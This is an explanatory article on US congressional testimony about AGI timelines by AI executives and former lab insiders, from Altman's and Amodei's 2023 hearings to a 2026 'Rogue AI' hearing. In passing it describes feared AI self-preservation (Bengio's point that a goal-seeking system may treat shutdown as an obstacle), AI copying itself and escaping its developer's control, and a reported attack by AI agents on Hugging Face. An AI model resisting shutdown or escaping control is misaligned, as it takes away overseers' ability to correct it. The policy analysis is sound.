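# Congressional testimony on AGI timelines by AI executives and former lab insiders

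## Hearings, witnesses and what counts as a dated forecast

Much of what the US Congress has heard about the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) has come from the people building it, who stand to gain or lose from what Congress decides.

Since May 2023, executives of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have told House and Senate committees how soon they expect AI to become dangerous or reach human level. So have insiders, meaning people who once worked for an AI developer or sat on its board. Academics and non-profit researchers have testified alongside them. Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most work, and superintelligence means AI better than the best humans at essentially every intellectual task. The witnesses used their own definitions, and their dates for AGI are hard to interpret without them.

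### How a committee hears a witness

Witnesses testify before congressional committees only by invitation. Committee staff identify candidates and often interview them, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the non-partisan Congressional Research Service. The chair then usually sends a formal letter with the subject, the date and any limit on speaking time. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they may invite only witnesses who hold a particular view. Senators of the minority party can insist on calling their own witnesses on at least one day of hearings. They rarely invoke the rule formally because the two parties tend to agree on the list. The House has a minority witness rule too, but the chair decides whether those witnesses appear singly or as a panel (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

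People invited to testify can refuse. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, declined to appear at a Senate subcommittee hearing in September 2026 about an attack by his company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to the subcommittee's chair, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). A committee can respond to a refusal with a subpoena, a legal order to attend, but subpoenas are most common at investigative hearings. Because committees choose whom to invite and invitees can decline, witnesses are a poor sample of expert opinion. If most of a panel expects AGI soon, that partly reflects opinion in the field and partly the committee's choice of witnesses.

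Senate rules require witnesses to file written testimony at least one day before a hearing, except for hearings of the Appropriations Committee, and individual committees often ask for it one to three days ahead. The Congressional Research Service's guide to testimony, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), adds that committees seldom limit the length of the written statement but many limit speaking time, so the spoken opening is often only a selection from the written statement. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the printed record of a July 2023 hearing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tells senators that his written statement covers short-term, medium-term and long-term risks, then spends his few minutes on the medium-term ones. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark took a different approach in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), which has a brief main text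 followed by a much longer addendum on export controls, testing, government use of AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and energy.

Members then ask questions under time limits. House rules guarantee each committee member five minutes with each witness. Each Senate committee sets its own limit. Senators usually alternate between the parties by seniority, though some committees call on them in order of arrival. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the July 2023 hearing, allowed seven-minute rounds. Members send witnesses any questions they did not reach, or thought of later, in writing as "questions for the record". Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, answered one from Representative Seth Moulton about norms for the military use of AI, eleven weeks after the hearing.

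The public record of a hearing can therefore include a speech, a longer document, an oral exchange and some late correspondence. It also appears in stages. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, published a rush transcript of Altman's first Senate appearance the same day, with a warning to check quotations against the video. Senate committees must normally post a transcript or recording within 21 business days. The printed volume of the July 2023 hearing came out in 2024.

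### Oaths and false statements

Most committees rarely swear in witnesses at hearings about legislation. Oaths are more common at investigative hearings and, in the Senate, at confirmation hearings. Some panels, however, swear in every witness. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* mentions House committees with that tradition, and a House Homeland Security subcommittee followed it at a June 2026 hearing on AI security, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. In July 2023 Blumenthal asked Amodei and the two professors beside him to stand and take the oath, "in accordance with the custom of our Committee".

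Lying to Congress can be a crime even when the witness is not under oath. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) describes two relevant statutes. Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to "knowingly and willfully" make a materially false statement to the federal government, under oath or not. For Congress, it covers administrative matters and a committee's "investigations and reviews". The Service considers congressional hearings covered, though a hearing held only to discuss a bill may be a borderline case under that wording. Section 1621, the general perjury statute, applies to sworn testimony, and prosecutors must prove the falsehood with two witnesses or with one witness and corroborating evidence. Either offence carries up to five years in prison.

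Neither section 1001 nor the perjury law punishes a sincere prediction that turns out wrong. Under section 1001 the government must show that the speaker knew the statement was false, or chose not to know, and meant to deceive. Perjury requires that the witness did not believe the testimony. An executive who told senators to expect AGI by 2028 while predicting 2045 in private memos might in principle face prosecution. Hedged wording further protects a witness, because the Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* that literally true testimony cannot be perjury, however misleading, and a forecast worded with "could" is nearly always literally true.

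The threat of prosecution does more to make testimony reliable on plain facts about a company than on AGI timelines. When Hawley asked in July 2023 how much of Anthropic Google owned, Amodei said he suspected a stake in the low double digits and would need to follow up. Anyone with the paperwork could check that answer. The oath does not guarantee a predicted date for AGI, which nobody could check.

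### The main hearings

Executives and insiders gave their dated forecasts mainly at six hearings. A Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal, with Hawley as its senior Republican, held the first three.

| Date | Committee | Title | Witnesses and their roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary, Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law | Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence | Sam Altman, chief executive, OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer, IBM; Gary Marcus, professor emeritus, New York University |
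| 25 July 2023 | Same subcommittee | Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation | Dario Amodei, chief executive, Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, professor, Université de Montréal, and scientific director, Mila; Stuart Russell, professor, University of California, Berkeley |
| 17 September 2024 | Same subcommittee | Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives | Helen Toner, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University, and former OpenAI board member; Margaret Mitchell, former Google AI researcher; William Saunders, former OpenAI technical staff; David Evan Harris, California Initiative for Technology and Democracy |
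| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee | Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation | Sam Altman, chief executive, OpenAI; Lisa Su, chief executive, AMD; Michael Intrator, chief executive, CoreWeave; Brad Smith, president, Microsoft |
| 25 June 2025 | House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead | Thomas Mahnken, president, Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments; Mark Beall, president of government affairs, The AI Policy Network; Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy, Anthropic |
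| 30 September 2026 | Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, disaster management subcommittee | Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, former OpenAI researcher; Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive, Apollo Research; Chris Painter, president, METR; Paul Ohm, law professor, Georgetown University; Kurt Gaudette, senior vice president, Dragos |

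A witness's official job title does not always show why they were called to testify. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists Toner only by her Georgetown post, although she sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Two of the 2026 witnesses came from Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour and do not build frontier models, so neither man testified as an AI company's executive.

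Five senators attended in July 2023, while the transcript of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) lists sixteen members as present.

Some executives testified to Congress about subjects other than AGI timelines. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, and KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) describes a hearing about how Nvidia's most advanced chips were reaching China. Two days earlier he had answered questions from House committee leaders behind closed doors, so the public depends largely on what the members say about that session.

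### The four parts of a dated forecast

A checkable forecast includes a capability, a date by which it will exist, a probability, and the condition the forecast depends on. Few witnesses gave all four, and a missing part is easy to overlook when the sentence contains a number of years.

Consider two invented statements from December 2025:

- "An AI that can do most jobs could be built in as little as three years."
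- "There is a 50% chance that an AI able to do most jobs will exist by the end of 2028."

Both statements refer to the end of 2028, and a senator might well remember them as the same claim. The first gives only the earliest date the speaker thinks possible. Someone who puts the chance of such AI by then at 5% could honestly make that statement, and so could someone who puts it at 80%. The statement would not be wrong if 2028 ended without such AI, because it is not a prediction that the AI will arrive by then. The second speaker gives a midpoint, meaning that the AI is as likely as not to arrive by then.

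The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not; lower is better. If the AI does not arrive by the end of 2028, a forecaster who said 50% scores 0.25, one who said 5% scores 0.0025, and one who said 90% scores 0.81. "As little as three years" gives no *p*, so it cannot be scored. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a single one reveals little about a witness's skill. Several dates with different probabilities would reveal more.

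Witnesses have given both verbal estimates and numerical probabilities. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) uses "plausible" and "as little as three years", while *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives about 50% by the end of 2028. Altman was "confident" in his 2025 testimony, which suggests a high probability without stating one. Clark's phrase "could be buildable" is hedged twice, since "buildable" concerns only whether developers will be able to make the system, and "could" makes even that uncertain.

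A relative date runs from the day of the hearing, so Amodei's "2 to 3 years" in July 2023 ends in July 2026. Altman's deadline was the end of President Trump's time in office, which is January 2029. A range can also be too wide to guide a legislator. Altman recalled in *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025) that his co-founder Greg Brockman had told a Senate hearing in 2016 that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away.

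The condition is the part of a forecast that witnesses most often left unstated. Amodei did state one, describing what would follow from "a straightforward extrapolation" of the systems of 2023. An invented example is "If nothing slows the work, AI will run its own research by 2029." If a chip shortage or a new law slows the work, the forecast no longer applies, and the witness was neither right nor wrong. A vague condition can excuse any miss, so a careful listener asks in advance what would count as slowing. Warnings to Congress are also hard to judge because the witness usually hopes that legislators will prevent the predicted harm. If they pass a testing law and no attack follows, that does not show that the witness was mistaken.

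### What the witnesses meant by AGI

The capability causes the most confusion of the four parts, because witnesses gave dates for quite different things. Amodei's date was for AI that could supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon, which falls far short of AGI. Witnesses who spoke of human-level AI, or of something beyond it, used different thresholds.

| Witness | Term | How broad | How good | Works on its own? |
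|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, July 2023 | AGI | "every relevant dimension" | Matches or exceeds humans | Not stated |
| Saunders, September 2024, giving OpenAI's definition | AGI | "most economically valuable work" | Outperforms humans | Yes, "highly autonomous" |
| Altman, May 2025 | AGI | "many fields" | Human level, on increasingly complex problems | Not stated |
| Clark, June 2025 | Powerful AI | Not stated | "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Not stated |
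| Kokotajlo, September 2026 | Superintelligence | Everything | Better than the best humans, and also faster and cheaper | Not stated |

Saunders told senators that OpenAI defined AGI as AI that could act on its own over long periods and do most of the jobs that people do. Eight months later Altman, who called AGI "a weakly defined term", offered a looser definition. A system that answered hard questions in medicine, law and physics as well as a professional, but could not work alone on a project for a week, might meet Altman's definition but would not meet the one Saunders gave. So if Altman announces before January 2029 that AGI has arrived, he could be right by his own definition even if AI still cannot do most jobs.

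Russell's definition is the hardest of the three to meet, because a system that falls short in any one relevant respect fails. He told senators that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were not AGI but "a piece of the puzzle". The three definitions all leave unclear whether physical work counts. If a forecaster includes economically valuable physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing, AGI requires capable robots as well as capable software, which could move the date by years.

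Bengio used the term "human-level intelligence" in his opening remarks without defining it. Clark avoided the term AGI in his written testimony, but his replacement, powerful AI, is no easier to test. He described it as a major advance on the systems of the day, and the image of a country of geniuses suggests great numbers as well as great ability, but neither specifies what an observer in 2027 should measure.

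Kokotajlo defined superintelligence strictly, but his estimate of 50% by the end of 2028 was for an earlier step, automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI with little human work. Hobbhahn was referring to the same step when he said at that hearing that leading laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. Automated research might lead to superintelligence quickly, as Kokotajlo fears, or slowly if experiments and computing power hold it back. Nobody knows how long this would take, so Kokotajlo's estimate does not give a date for superintelligence.

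## Executives who warned of dangerous systems within years and asked for regulation

In 2023, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei testified ten weeks apart before the same Senate subcommittee, and both said the government should regulate companies like theirs before AI grew much more powerful. Altman proposed rules for any model above a certain level of ability but did not say when he expected companies to build a dangerous one. Amodei warned that a particular danger could arrive in two to three years and urged the senators to have rules in place by then.

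### Altman's licensing proposal

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) presented AGI as OpenAI's purpose but gave no date for it. He wrote that the company existed to ensure that AGI benefited everyone, and that its non-profit parent alone would govern any AGI the company built. He described the models of the time far more modestly, as statistical prediction machines that worked much like a phone's autocomplete, but on a much larger scale.

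Altman did not give senators a date for AGI at the hearing on 16 May either. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record, Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then asked Altman for his biggest nightmare, suggesting that he may have had jobs in mind. Altman replied that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, and that it would fully automate some jobs but better ones would follow. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor on the panel who thought AGI might be 50 years off, remarked that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways, which he did not list.

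Altman was more specific about a nearer risk. After Hawley described language models that could predict voters' opinions, Altman said one of his greatest concerns was models' ability to manipulate people and give them disinformation individually, because the models were improving and an election was due the next year.

Hawley asked Altman about an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. According to Hendrix's transcript, Altman replied that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. Near the end of the hearing, he said he was unsure how far away much more capable systems were, but that it might not be very far. Neither remark commits him to a date for AGI, since the first covered only OpenAI's plans for six months and the second would fit a system arriving in 2028 or in 2040.

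In his prepared opening, Altman suggested that the government might require licences and tests for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared this with nuclear power, where a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it can build a plant. Altman agreed that AI companies should need licences too, and that a specialised agency should issue them and be able to take them away.

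Altman gave his most detailed proposal for regulation when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses which rules they would write. He wanted a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and enforce safety standards. The standards would require a model to pass tests before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit whether the model met the standards.

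The scheme depends heavily on where the threshold falls. Altman said computing power would be the easiest measure, but he would prefer to define the threshold by what a model can do. Researchers, start-ups and open-source developers with less capable models could then work under a lighter framework. When a senator pressed him for examples, he first offered to send a considered answer later, then suggested models that could change a person's beliefs or behaviour and models that could help create new biological agents. Persuasion is an awkward threshold because advertising also changes people's beliefs, and Altman had told Hawley that morning how much he worried about the persuasive power of models already in use.

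Congress could regulate by capability threshold without knowing whether dangerous AI was three years away or thirty, because the rule would apply whenever a company built a model that crossed the threshold. The agency would already have authority over AGI if it came early, and few companies would need a licence in the meantime if it came late. The date still affects how fast Congress has to work, since a new agency takes time to set up and needs tests that distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

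Altman cited OpenAI's own practice as evidence that such tests were possible. The company had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before release, and outside experts had probed it for information about weapons, among other things. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had examined whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own. But Altman conceded in writing that OpenAI could not anticipate every abuse or failure. The company therefore released models gradually, watched how people used them and corrected what went wrong. That method suits harms that a company can notice and fix, such as spam or bad advice, but offers little protection against a single misuse that kills many people.

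Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, doubted that an American agency could do anything about developers abroad. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities around the world, as a precedent for global rules. He admitted the idea sounded naive, but argued that the most powerful models need large numbers of scarce chips, and that the United States has enough power over the companies in the chip supply chain to set standards other countries would have to follow.

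Christina Montgomery of IBM, the other company witness, did not think AI needed a new agency. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, rather than the technology itself. Her approach works well when a bank uses AI to judge loan applications, since regulators can inspect the bank, but badly when a terrorist asks a chatbot for help. Altman's proposal makes most sense if some models are dangerous regardless of who sells them or for what purpose, and in July the subcommittee heard a detailed argument that such models were coming.

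### Why Amodei expected fast progress

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them.

- **Short-term risks** existed already or soon would. They included bias, breaches of privacy and copyright, factual errors and propaganda.
- **Medium-term risks** were two to three years away. AI systems might by then be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them for large-scale destruction, above all in biology. The same skills could shift the balance of power between nations.
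- **Long-term risks** would come from AI that acts on its own. People might struggle to control such systems, and at the extreme a powerful enough one could threaten humanity as a whole.

He gave no date for the long-term risks in his written statement. He considered them too abstract and distant for lawmakers to tackle directly, and thought dealing with nearer risks would be good practice.

Amodei also addressed the objection that someone who expects these dangers should not be building the technology. He said that the benefits would be profound if people could manage the risks, that adversaries would build it if America did not, and that the best ways of making powerful AI safe often require powerful AI.

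He based his forecast on how fast AI systems were becoming more powerful. He measured a system's power roughly as the product of three quantities: the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips, and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He said the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year.

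The rates Amodei gave the senators can be multiplied together, though he did not do so in his testimony. At the slow end of each range, the product grows about 5.7 times a year (2 × √2 × 2, since doubling every two years means growing by √2 each year). At the fast end, it grows 20 times a year (5 × 2 × 2). Two years at the slow rate would multiply the total by 32, and three years at the fast rate would multiply it by 8,000.

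Even the low figure is a large increase, and it supports his advice that Congress should write policy for technology two or three years ahead. But the product measures what goes into training a model. It doesn't show how much better at biology a model becomes when that total grows 32-fold, which the forecast depends on.

Amodei relied mostly on experience for the link. He was one of the researchers who first documented smooth, rapid improvement in AI, at OpenAI in 2018, and he said the trend had held many times since. As an example, he said that two years earlier people had thought it absurd that an AI system could tell a good joke, but by 2023 chatbots frequently did. He cited no source for the three growth rates. A smooth overall trend is also weaker evidence about any single skill. A model can improve steadily at language for years while remaining useless at a particular task, then master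 it quite quickly, so the general trend can't be used to predict the year a model will gain a specific dangerous ability.

### From a six-month study to a forecast

Amodei's evidence on biology came from Anthropic's own research. The company had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether language models could help people misuse biology. He built an argument on it in four steps:

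1. Some steps in causing harm with biology require specialised knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks.
2. The models of 2023 could supply some of that knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably.
3. If progress continued at the same pace, there was a substantial risk that models would be able to supply all of it in two to three years.
4. Many more people would then have the technical ability to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

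Only the second step is a finding from the study, and the testimony does not give enough detail to judge how strong it was. Amodei said he would describe the results "at a very coarse level of detail". He did not say how many experts took part, what they asked the models to do or how often the models got it right. A model could be called incomplete and unreliable whether it answered correctly one time in twenty or half the time. He also did not describe any comparison with people using only the internet and textbooks, which is how researchers measure uplift, the amount by which AI improves a person's chances of success.

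Publishing such results in full might help an attacker, which is a good reason not to do so. Amodei offered a private briefing to any interested senator. Anthropic had already briefed government officials and private research institutes, and he reported that all of them found the results disquieting. He also said that Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had raised similar concerns with the Senate in March. This gives the findings some support, but the officials were reacting to Anthropic's account of its own study, and Matheny's concerns did not replicate it. The study appears neither in Amodei's statement nor among the documents listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record, so anyone relying on that record has to take the company's word for the findings.

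The extrapolation in the third step also needs model results from at least two points in time, and Amodei reported results only from 2023. Anthropic may have tested older and smaller models, which would have given him a trend in the right skill, but he did not mention any such tests. He did not put a number on "substantial risk" either, so nobody can score the forecast.

Amodei's most important assumption, which his fourth step requires, is that scarce knowledge is the main obstacle to biological attacks now, or close to it. He asserted this without offering the senators any evidence. He told them that the difficulty of obtaining specialised knowledge was "one of the things that currently keeps us safe", which implies that there are others. An attacker also needs laboratory skill, equipment, materials and the wish to kill a great many people. A model that explains every step could greatly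 increase the number of people capable of an attack if knowledge is the main obstacle, but would increase it only a little if practical skill is, because people don't acquire that skill by reading an explanation.

Amodei's case for acting does not depend on all of this being right. A large biological attack would be so harmful that even a modest chance of one would justify safety tests, which would be a small burden by comparison. A government that waited for proof might not act until after an attack. Amodei gave these risks priority because they combined "imminence and severity". The gaps in the evidence weaken his estimate of when the danger would arrive more than his case for acting. From what he presented, a listener could reasonably conclude that the danger was real and growing, but had little basis for preferring three years to six.

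In his written statement, Amodei warned of a risk that AI would fill in all the missing steps "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", but he left that condition out of his spoken opening. The condition matters because Anthropic had already added some guardrails. It had trained its models to be less likely to answer potentially harmful questions about biology, and had built systems to detect and stop users who broke its rules. Amodei argued that this would not be enough, because less careful people could build their own AI, steal a model from a company or adapt an openly released one. Anyone who checks the forecast later has to choose whether to test what a model can do with its safeguards removed or what an ordinary customer can get out of it.

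### What Amodei asked for

Amodei's policy recommendations included securing the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the trained models stored on companies' servers. He also recommended requiring companies that develop the most advanced systems, including his own, to meet strict cybersecurity standards. A thief who copied a trained model would get the benefit of all the computing used to train it for almost nothing.

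Amodei also asked for a testing and auditing regime like those for cars and aeroplanes. Developers would have to test new models regularly during training and again before release, and government security experts and other third parties would run some of the tests. Tests for the misuse of biology, computer systems and radiological materials would take priority. Others could cover bias, privacy, child safety, copyright and whether a system could escape human control. Seven companies, including Anthropic, had promised the White House some testing of this kind the Friday before the hearing. Amodei wanted Congress to require it for all models and to keep any model that failed off the market.

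He wrote that there was a real possibility that strict standards would slow AI development substantially, because companies find AI systems hard to control even when they prioritize safety, and that this slowdown might be necessary. He hoped that companies would instead compete to be the first able to release the next generation of systems safely.

Finally, he asked for funding for research on measurement. Testing AI was a young science, and it was hard to find out everything a model could do without releasing it widely, which creates the risk. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, oversee the work, and he supported the proposed National AI Research Resource, which would help researchers outside the companies study AI. His two-to-three-year forecast matters most for this proposal. If dangerous models were fifteen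 years away, scientists could develop good tests before Congress wrote the rules, but on Amodei's timetable both had to happen at once.

He presented the requests as a package. Control of the supply chain would keep the United States far enough ahead of its adversaries to adopt strict rules without falling behind, and better measurement would make those rules meaningful. But a national lead helps only if companies use it to work on safety, and American companies were racing one another as well as China. Voluntary testing would put careful companies at a disadvantage, which is a good argument for making the tests compulsory.

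Amodei and Altman both asked for required tests before release and for outside auditors. Altman's main proposal was a licensing agency. When Hawley asked the witnesses for their top recommendations, Amodei said he was open to a new agency or to wider powers for existing ones. He cared more about speed than about which option was chosen, saying "whatever we do, it has to happen fast."

### What Amodei said when senators asked how soon

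In his second round of questions, Blumenthal said he thought all three witnesses agreed that "superhuman AI" was perhaps a couple of years away, but none of them had told the hearing that. Amodei neither accepted nor corrected the claim. He repeated his forecast about biology and added that the risks from "truly autonomous models" would take longer, though perhaps not a whole lot longer. He never gave the subcommittee a date by which AI would surpass people, and a system can act on its own without being better than people at most things.

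Amodei mentioned autonomy again when Hawley asked about the supply of chips from Taiwan. He said that moving chip production to the United States would likely take five to seven years, and asked the others to correct him. He said the most frightening uses of AI were two to three years off, and truly autonomous AI was "maybe not much longer". On those figures, new American factories would open after the period that worried him most. That is a better argument for controlling where existing chips go than for relying on new factories.

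His improvised answers did not always match his prepared ones.

| When Amodei said it | Prepared? | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement | Yes | A "substantial risk" that AI can fill in all the missing steps in biological misuse | 2 to 3 years, without guardrails |
| Spoken opening | Yes | The same, enabling many more people to carry out attacks | 2 to 3 years |
| Answer to Blumenthal on superhuman AI | No | Biological risks | "Likely" in 2 to 3 years |
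| Same answer | No | Risks from truly autonomous models | Later, but perhaps not by much |
| Answer to Hawley on chips | No | Truly autonomous AI | Perhaps not much longer than 2 to 3 years |
| Answer to Hawley on priorities | No | Biological risks | 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024 |
| Same answer | No | Risks of AI copying itself | An unspecified period after the biological risks |

Amodei sounded surer of the biological risk as the afternoon went on, moving from "substantial risk" to "likely". His prepared forecast pointed to July 2025 at the earliest, but his closing answer allowed for 2024, at most 17 months away. In that answer he said he "would really target" the years he named, which could mean either that he expected the danger then or that Congress should have protections in place by then. A deadline would fit the written forecast quite well, because rules have to be ready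 before the danger arrives.

The prepared version deserves more weight as a forecast, since Amodei had time to choose his words and the study is at least loosely relevant to it. The improvised answers may be closer to what he privately believed, but he gave no evidence for the earlier date or for his remarks on autonomy. When Blumenthal asked about AutoGPT, a program that had chatbots take actions on the internet, Amodei said such systems were not very effective and not yet particularly dangerous, though they gave him a taste of what he feared.

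Blumenthal kept the record open for two weeks so senators could send written questions. The printed volume's table of contents lists none, so there is no later answer from Amodei reconciling the different dates.

### The two academics on the July panel

The other witnesses that afternoon, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were professors. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) gave the senators a range of dates for human-level AI, which Amodei did not. He expected it within a few years to a couple of decades, or roughly between 2026 and the early 2040s. He defined human-level systems as comparable to or stronger than people on most cognitive tasks. This definition excludes physical work, so his range did not depend on progress in robotics.

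Bengio had previously put human-level AI somewhere between a few decades and a century away. Systems such as ChatGPT changed his mind. He wrote that the scientific method behind them was not revolutionary, but that he was surprised by how much more capable they became with large amounts of data and computing power. He still thought something was missing, mainly in reasoning, though his own work led him to think a breakthrough there could be close. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Yann LeCun, believed researchers probably had all the necessary ingredients already. Bengio wrote that Hinton and LeCun shared his revised range.

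A leading expert's change of mind is evidence that progress had been faster than expected. It is also evidence that experts forecast AI badly, and an estimate that fell by decades so quickly might rise again. Bengio seemed to accept this when he told Blumenthal that the timing of superhuman AI was very uncertain, that it could take a few years or a couple of decades, and that "research is impossible to predict".

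He argued that if human-level AI arrived within five years, scientists, regulators and international organisations would probably not be ready to deal with the threats it posed. He also warned that people could lose control of an AI system "in as little as a few years", because a system that pursues a goal may come to treat being switched off as an obstacle. He expected systems that reached human level to surpass it, since computers can share what they learn and copy themselves. To accept his case for urgency, a legislator only needs to think that human-level AI might arrive within five years and that the safeguards would take longer than that to build.

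Some of Bengio's spoken figures had much less support. He told Blumenthal that, by his calculations, good regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI by perhaps a factor of 100. He did not show the calculations, and nobody asked to see them.

Russell gave no number of years in his spoken testimony, but he said that many researchers saw AGI "on the horizon" and that progress was rapid. By the figures he had seen, AGI start-ups were receiving about $10 billion a month, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. His written statement included a story about Ernest Rutherford, which Blumenthal read out. On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a conference that anyone who hoped to get power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Less than twelve years later the United States had atomic bombs. The story is a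 good reason to distrust an expert who says that AGI is impossible or centuries away, but it isn't evidence that AGI is near, because people have also expected breakthroughs too soon.

Russell's main proposal did not depend on a date. He wanted regulators to take any AI system off the market if it broke certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons, until its developer could show that it would never do so again. He argued that this penalty would give companies a strong reason to understand their systems, or to redesign them so that they could be understood.

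## Former insiders who said AGI could come soon and the companies were not ready

Fourteen months after Amodei gave his forecast, the same Senate subcommittee heard from people who had left AI companies. In *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Senator Richard Blumenthal's office described the hearing as the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress and promised first-hand accounts of the industry. The four witnesses on 17 September 2024 included William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, and Helen Toner, who had sat on its board. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case to a Senate homeland security subcommittee two years later.

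The former insiders argued that people at the leading companies expect very powerful AI within years, or at most a couple of decades, and that the companies put far more effort into making AI capable than making it safe. They also said that staff who notice the problem have little legal protection if they talk about it. Kokotajlo said he resigned from OpenAI partly to speak more freely. These claims depend on one another. Slow safety work would be much less alarming if AGI were fifty years away, and Congress would need former staff less if current staff could speak.

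### What Toner said people in the companies expected

In her written testimony, Toner (2024) told senators that insiders and the public disagreed most about AGI, which she defined as AI roughly as smart as a human. She said outsiders tended to dismiss it as science fiction or a marketing ploy, while scientists and engineers at the companies treated it as an entirely serious goal. She named seven companies that openly pursued it: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. Many of the people involved thought they could build it within 10 or 20 years, and some thought it could take as little as one to three years.

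Toner was reporting other people's estimates and did not herself know how long the country had to prepare. After two and a half years on OpenAI's board and eight years working on AI policy, she was well placed to know what insiders thought, but she had not surveyed them. Her "some" could mean a third of the researchers at these companies or a few dozen people. The full range is also very wide, from 2025 to 2044.

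Blumenthal opened the hearing by saying that AGI had seemed 10 or 20 years away and that the latest prediction before the committee was "one to three years." Toner gives the same figures in her written statement but attributes the shorter one to a minority of insiders, a qualification Blumenthal left out.

She also said insiders expected so much because many top researchers and engineers saw more than a decade of steady progress behind them and plenty of room for more. The people who built ChatGPT saw it as one step in years of progress, though it may have looked like a sudden leap to the public. This belief in further progress was why the companies were spending billions of dollars. The spending is good evidence that they were sincere but weaker evidence that they were right, because an investor may reasonably back a project with a 10% chance of an enormous return.

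Toner thought that arguments about the definition of AGI distracted legislators. In her view, the important point for policy was that a great deal of money and talent was going into machines that could do more and more of the tasks that once only people could do. A senator can accept and act on that without choosing a definition, though the timeline estimates are harder to use without one.

Many of the same people thought AGI could be disastrous. Toner quoted public remarks by company heads, including Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something would go catastrophically wrong for human civilisation. She found it jarring that companies with such expectations took so little care over safety and who should decide how to build the technology.

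### Saunders's three-year forecast

Unlike Toner, Saunders gave his own forecast. Using OpenAI's definition of AGI, which covers most economically valuable work, he said it was plausible that someone could build it in as little as three years, or by September 2027.

Saunders cited as evidence o1, a model OpenAI had announced a few days before the hearing. He had trained for years in high school for an international computer science competition, and he told senators that OpenAI had gone from a system that could not qualify for it to one that won a gold medal and did better than he had, in an area relevant to his own job.

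The result showed how quickly a model could improve at something difficult. But a competition problem has a clear statement, a time limit and an answer that a computer can check. Most software engineers do vaguer work that takes weeks, such as finding out what a customer needs or changing an old program without breaking it. Saunders's definition of AGI covers that kind of work and most other jobs. He told senators that there were "still significant gaps to close" but did not say what they were. Working independently for long periods was probably one of them. According to Hendrix's transcript, Toner told Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were still "pretty basic". The companies hoped to start with agents that could book a flight or schedule a meeting.

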